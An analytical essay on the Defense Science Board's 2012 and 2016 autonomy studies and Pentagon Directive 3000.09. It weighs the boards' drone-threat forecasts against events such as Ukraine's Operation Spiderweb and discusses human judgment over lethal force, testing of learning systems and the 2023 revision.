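- **Attack on the United States.** The enemy would need long-range drones, aircraft carriers or nearby bases, for example in Cuba. American air defenses could deal with drones the size of a Predator, though high-flying ones might be harder to stop. The task force did not expect drones to change this scenario much in the near or medium term.
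- **US attack on the enemy's homeland.** Drones could locate American carriers for other weapons to strike, and perhaps attack ships themselves. The task force called this "a very serious threat". With more autonomy on board, the drones could carry on when American forces jammed their radio links.
- **Regional war.** As in Korea in the 1950s, the two sides would fight in a third country while the enemy's own territory remained a sanctuary. If that territory was close, the enemy could send large numbers of small drones directly into battle. The task force considered this a serious threat, because American forces would have to fend them off while operating their own aircraft.
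- **Surveillance short of war.** Drones that needed neither stealth nor weapons could track American ships and troops cheaply. They could force carriers to keep their distance and leave American forces more exposed if fighting began.

The task force thought weaker enemies might gain even more from drones. The United States had few defenses against small drones except fighters and surface-to-air missiles, which cost far more than their targets. Even unarmed drones on random paths would endanger American aircraft, like a flock of geese at the end of a runway. An enemy that could watch American troops from the air, even in one area, could ambush them or force them to disperse.

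Such enemies might also smuggle cheap drones into the United States, or build them there, and fly them over military bases. The task force took this idea from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. It judged that the drones would probably destroy few American forces, but that the public alarm could rival that after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How the forecasts have fared

The prediction about cheap drones in large numbers has come true, though a major power has been among the heaviest users. Russia launched about 90 missiles and drones a day at Ukraine in January 2025 and 140 a day in August, according to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), and 95–97% of them were drones. Missiles still do more damage per shot because they carry larger warheads and are harder to intercept.

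The task force was right that onboard autonomy could defeat jamming. Some drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target and finish the attack after losing their radio link. Others are immune to jamming without any autonomy, because the pilot controls them through a thin optical fiber that trails behind the drone.

In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. The next month, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The task force had anticipated both kinds of incident in 2012, giving the services more than a decade to prepare.

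The best test of the report's view of smuggled drones came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases in an operation called Spiderweb. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how agents smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks. More than 100 drones struck four airfields, one of them in Siberia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds that an attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

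Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft. Militarnyi's *Russia Lost 34% of Strategic Aviation in Spiderweb Operation* quotes a NATO official who said at least 40 were damaged, 10 to 13 of them completely destroyed. RBC-Ukraine's *Operation Spiderweb cripples 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, German general says* reports the general's estimate that 10% of the long-range fleet was damaged. The Insider considered the most credible figure to be 12 to 14 bombers out of service, or about 20% of those ready for combat.

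The percentages differ partly because nobody knows how many of Russia's bombers could fly. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) reports that Russia had up to 58 Tu-95 bombers before the attack, though one expert thought only 26 were operational. Satellite images confirmed hits on eight, which is 14% of the whole fleet but 31% of the operational aircraft, if all eight could fly.

Even the lowest estimate is hard to reconcile with the task force's forecast. Drones that cost less than $1,000 each disabled long-range bombers that Russia cannot easily replace, because it stopped building those types in the early 1990s. The United States has the same weakness because it built its last B-52 in 1962.

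The effect on the war is less clear. The Insider found that Russian raids on Ukraine intensified after the attack, and that the surviving bombers flew more missions than before. But Russia moved many of them to the Far East, which lengthened a typical mission from four or five hours to about 23. With missions that long, a Tu-95 could reach its reported yearly limit of 200 engine hours in eight or nine flights, so the damage may grow as the aircraft wear out. The evidence better supports what the task force said about publicity. BBC's *Ukraine's audacious drone attack sends critical message to Russia* called the operation "a spectacular propaganda coup", though the BBC could not verify Ukraine's claim of $7 billion in damage.

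In fairness, the task force had in mind weak groups acting inside the United States, whereas a state security service spent about 18 months preparing Spiderweb, and the Russian bombers stood in the open with little more than car tires for protection. The task force's larger mistake was to consider smuggling only as a tactic of weaker enemies and to assume that an equally strong enemy would need carriers or foreign bases to attack the United States with drones. Ukraine used trucks as its bases, and a state with China's resources could do the same, so the reassuring conclusion about the first scenario no longer holds.

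The task force was right to worry about cheap unmanned vehicles, but an enemy could make them dangerous without solving the hard problems of autonomy. Spiderweb achieved its surprise with "first-person view" drones, which a pilot normally steers through the drone's own camera.

The report's final recommendation cautioned against "mirroring", the assumption that the best answer to an advanced enemy drone is a more advanced American one. The drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones are mostly cheap. At the Russian airfields, hangars and closer inspection of trucks would probably have helped more than better drones. Russia responded by moving its bombers farther away, and its main base for the Tu-95 is now Ukrainka, the one airfield that the attackers failed to reach.

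## Directive 3000.09 and the Board's second study of 2016

On 21 November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board forwarded its report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no other country had yet announced a policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The directive binds the whole department, while the Board only advises it. There is little evidence that the report shaped the directive, although the two appeared close together and both deal with testing, interfaces and training.

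### What the directive requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define the phrase. The directive permits some weapons to choose and attack targets on their own, so the phrase can't mean that a person must approve every shot. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic guns as missiles approach has presumably exercised judgment, even though nobody approves each burst of fire.

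The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, and sets out what each class may do without special approval:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, choose the moment to fire and guide the missile. These weapons may use lethal force. If an armed drone loses its radio link, it must not start picking new targets.
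- **Autonomous weapons** can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. They may use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.
- **Human-supervised autonomous weapons** are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage. They may also defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, but may not select people as targets.

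Any other use needs senior review, so the directive bans no class of weapon outright. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive every requirement of this review except the legal one.

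Other requirements apply whether or not a weapon needs senior review. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do. The directive excludes unarmed drones, cyber operations and mines, so it does not cover most of what the Board's task force studied.

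### Did the report influence it?

The task force's co-chairs signed the report on 11 June 2012, and it was public by about the end of August, so it could have influenced officials working on the directive that autumn. But a policy for the whole department has to pass through many offices, and drafting had probably begun before the report came out.

The documents also came from different parts of the Pentagon. The task force wrote for the under secretary for acquisition, while the under secretary for policy issued the directive. But acquisition officials had an interest in the directive, which made their chief one of the three approvers, and they could have shared the task force's findings with the policy office.

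The directive does not list the 2012 report among its eight references. This is only weak evidence that the report had no influence, because all eight are the department's own rules and an advisory report would have been out of place. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) provides stronger evidence. It cites the 2012 report and, a few pages later, describes the directive in some detail, but it attributes the directive to a "comprehensive review of policy and procedures" by the department and does not credit the Board. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, did brief the Board, but in February 2015, for the second study.

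The 2012 report and the directive are most alike on testing. The task force had recommended that the acquisition chief start research into new test methods, and the directive gave that official, who was the obvious person for the job, responsibility for research priorities, including "the development of new methods". The directive also relies on regression testing, in which engineers retest software after a change to see whether anything has broken. The task force had warned that testers used to checking every requirement this way would find autonomy software particularly hard to test.

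The task force wanted displays that made the basis of a machine's decisions clearer, while the directive requires only feedback on the system's status. A screen showing that a weapon is tracking three boats would satisfy the directive, but the operator might still not know why the software selected them. The task force also wanted training to build trust. The directive instead requires operators and commanders to understand a weapon's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations", which is a sounder basis for relying on it.

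The directive contains none of the report's distinctive ideas, such as the command echelons, the trade spaces or the definition of autonomy that the Pentagon's research planners later borrowed. It covers testing, controls and training, as any rules for complicated weapons would have to. Its drafters may have read the report, but there is no evidence that they used it.

### Weapons and rules of engagement

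The report says little about weapons, and its position on them is mixed. The Defense Science Board's task force called a human in the loop essential for weapons release. But the task force also listed "overly restrictive rules of engagement" and legal issues over lethal strikes by unmanned systems among "self-imposed vulnerabilities." It also urged the Pentagon to address the development of autonomous ground combat systems to counter an enemy's.

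Wanting a person to approve every strike is compatible with thinking that the rules of engagement allow too few strikes. But the task force did not name a rule it would relax or explain why any rule went too far. Directive 3000.09 treats rules of engagement as limits that operators must obey. However, it is looser than the task force's remark on human approval, because it lets supervised weapons defend a base or ship without a person approving each target.

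The directive also exposes a weakness in the task force's claim that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. The department defined human supervision more strictly, as the ability to step in and stop an attack, and made it a feature of only some autonomous weapons, so others may have no supervisor in that sense.

### A return to levels?

The directive's classes look rather like a short version of the scales that the task force wanted to abolish. A semi-autonomous weapon that asks its operator to confirm a target is close to step 5 of Sheridan's scale, where the operator must approve an action. A human-supervised weapon resembles step 6, where the operator can only veto it.

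But the directive avoids the mistakes the task force criticized. It classifies weapons by a single function, selecting and engaging targets, so a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if a person picks its targets. The directive also doesn't treat its classes as stages of development. If anything, requiring senior review for the more autonomous classes gives engineers a reason to avoid them.

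Some "fire and forget" missiles find their targets only after launch. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the targets they chose. The same missile, fired into a crowded strait, might hit a ship that nobody had selected. The missile's class therefore depends partly on how people use it, which fits the task force's view that autonomy is not a property of the machine alone.

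### The critics and the 2023 version

In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud (2012) described the policy as "at first glance a stony rejection" of calls for a broad ban on autonomous weapons. In his view, it set a presumption that the United States would develop and use them. He quoted an instruction that commanders "shall" use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive.

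This quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. The full instruction requires commanders to use the weapons consistently with their design, testing, operator training and approval, but does not order them to use any. Gubrud's broader point still holds, because the directive provides a route to approval for every kind of autonomous weapon.

The Board's 2016 panel acknowledged that the directive did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but stressed that such weapons would face a much more rigorous review. It also quoted the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, according to which some homing weapons strike military targets with less risk of incidental harm. The lower risk is a reason to allow some autonomy in weapons, but it does not settle how much human judgment a weapon that selects its own targets should require.

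The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) states explicitly that the policy includes armed vehicles that people operate remotely or from on board. The new version also clarified which weapons need senior review. According to the department's announcement, systems that use AI must now follow the department's ethical principles for AI. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

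Human Rights Watch made the same complaint in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), which found that the new text "misses an opportunity to add clarity". The department had kept the ambiguous phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A flexible standard is useful because a missile defense system may have seconds to react while a bomber crew may have hours. But the department could have kept that flexibility and still set a minimum, such as requiring that a person always decide where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

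### The second study

In November 2014 the under secretary for acquisition asked the Board to study autonomy again. Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen of the Software Engineering Institute led a panel of more than 50 members, including Robin Murphy and James Shields, the co-chairs of the 2012 task force. C4ISRNET reported the study's public release on 24 August 2016, a year after the panel had stopped gathering information.

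The panel's job was to identify the obstacles to "greater operational use of autonomy". As in 2010, the Pentagon had already decided it wanted more autonomy when it asked for advice. This time the subject went well beyond unmanned vehicles. The panel distinguished "autonomy in motion", such as robots, from "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans, analyzes or advises.

| Subject | 2012 report | 2016 study | Result |
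|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Includes actions that are merely automatic | Requires a machine to choose among courses of action | Changed |
| Levels and framework | Drop levels; adopt a framework with three views | Only a general call for a way to divide tasks between people and machines | Mostly dropped |
| Trust | Build operators' trust | Match trust to what a machine can do; win over the public | Changed |
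| Testing | Develop new methods | Test throughout a system's life, especially if it learns | Expanded |
| Adversaries | Track hostile systems and include them in war games | The same, plus a permanent effort to defeat them | Expanded |
| Experiments | One open software project in each service | Ten pilot projects and five "stretch problems" | Expanded |

The 2016 definition reversed one of the 2012 report's main choices by classing systems that follow fixed rules without deviation as automated but not autonomous. An autonomous system must "independently compose and select among different courses of action", using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The steam-engine governor and the thermostat therefore no longer qualify. The panel still described autonomy as delegating a decision within boundaries, and repeated that no machine or person is truly autonomous.

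The narrower definition is closer to what worries people about autonomy, but it is harder to apply. An engineer can easily tell whether a machine acts without a person but may struggle to tell whether it has "understanding" of its situation. The panel itself did not apply the definition very strictly. It called Amazon's book-packaging line "fully autonomous" without showing that the line chose among courses of action.

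The panel said the 2012 report recognized that command and control of autonomous systems was an unsolved problem but did not address it further. This is a little unfair, since the task force's framework did cover who decides what at each echelon of command. The panel could have built on that, but its 26 recommendations do not mention the framework's echelons, mission phases or trade spaces.

### Trust and testing

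The Defense Science Board's second panel made trust, one of several complaints in 2012, its central issue. It considered too much trust dangerous, as well as too little. The panel wanted people to be able to tell during a mission whether a machine was still working within its "envelope of competence", and to intervene if it was not. It also wanted machines to record the reasons for their decisions so that investigators could study them afterward.

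The panel traced distrust to specific causes. A machine may use different sensors from its human partners, reason differently, fail to detect conditions it was not designed for, or pursue a different goal. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb for another attempt, a conflict that training pilots to trust the computer more would not have resolved.

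The supervision the panel described is a different kind of safeguard from the directive's. The directive requires that a supervisor be able to stop an attack, while the panel's diagram of a person "on the loop" shows the supervisor allowing the machine to act outside its designed limits to take advantage of new opportunities. The panel did reserve changes to the rules of engagement for people.

The panel also misdescribed the directive. It wrote that operators can intervene with human-supervised weapons "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". The directive permits the use of these weapons to defend against such attacks, but still requires that the operator be able to stop the weapons.

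The panel's discussion of testing concentrated on software that learns. It can't be tested exhaustively, because its behavior changes with experience and a new answer may be better than the one testers expected. The panel proposed starting with military logistics, where several delivery plans may be acceptable but testers can compare them using clear measures and make mistakes without causing deaths. Weapons would have to meet a stricter standard. The directive requires new tests after "any further changes to the system" once initial operational testing is over, and a weapon that learns in service may change on every mission. The panel asked how testing could work for such systems, but did not say how its proposed continuous testing would satisfy this rule.

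The panel also proposed running a simulator on the robot to test each command before the robot carried it out and block any that would break its operating rules. This could stop some dangerous actions, and even malicious commands, but only if the simulator predicted their effects correctly.

The Federation of American Scientists observed that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures of autonomous technology "in any depth". The panel did warn of "high-regret" outcomes and wanted independent teams to look for weaknesses at every stage of development. But it treated public objections largely as a communication problem. It recommended that every autonomy program have a plan for explaining its safeguards, citing the Army's experience of talking to the public about destroying chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch objected to the wording of the policy, which a communications plan would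 not address.

### Adversaries and pilot projects

By 2016 the threat of cheap drones was easier to document. The panel found a $400 drone on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba with autonomous flight control and a thermal sensor, able to carry a kilogram for 18 minutes. China was also using an underwater vehicle, the Haiyan, with a range of 1,000 kilometers and an endurance of 30 days. The panel also saw weaknesses to exploit in an enemy's drones, which might be fooled by decoys or receive more data than they could process. American systems would have similar weaknesses, and an enemy could "mis-train" a learning system by feeding it misleading experiences.

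The pilot projects were meant to show commanders what autonomy could do within a few years. One, estimated to cost $80 million over three years, would have surveillance aircraft analyze their own images and send back only what mattered. The "stretch problems" were more ambitious. In one, software would produce a new plan for an air campaign within an hour. The existing process took 12 hours and as many as 40 to 50 people for a large operation.

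The most contentious pilot project was a minefield of "autonomous lethal" underwater vehicles, which the Navy and DARPA would test together. The panel imagined smart mines and underwater vehicles that could tell fishing boats from warships. If such a vehicle selects and attacks ships by itself, it fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and would need senior review. But the directive exempts mines without defining them, so the Navy could argue that the whole minefield was exempt. Measuring how autonomous the vehicles were would not settle whether the exemption applied.

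### A "tipping point"

David and Nielsen wrote that advances in AI had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value, and that the Pentagon had to act immediately. The 2012 task force had used the same phrase more narrowly, for the market in ground and sea vehicles, where falling resistance and better, cheaper machines might soon bring a surge in purchases.

The second panel admitted that its claim was difficult to quantify, and it set no threshold for when autonomy had reached a tipping point. Some of its figures are weak evidence of autonomy because they only count drones. Americans registered more than 181,000 drones in the first two weeks of a new federal scheme, compared with about 11,000 unmanned aircraft in the military, but people still operated most of the military aircraft remotely.

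The 2016 study's evidence better supports a more modest claim, that companies were developing the underlying technology faster than the Pentagon was and selling much of it to anyone who could pay. That was reason enough to prepare for enemies who used it, whether or not autonomy had reached a tipping point.
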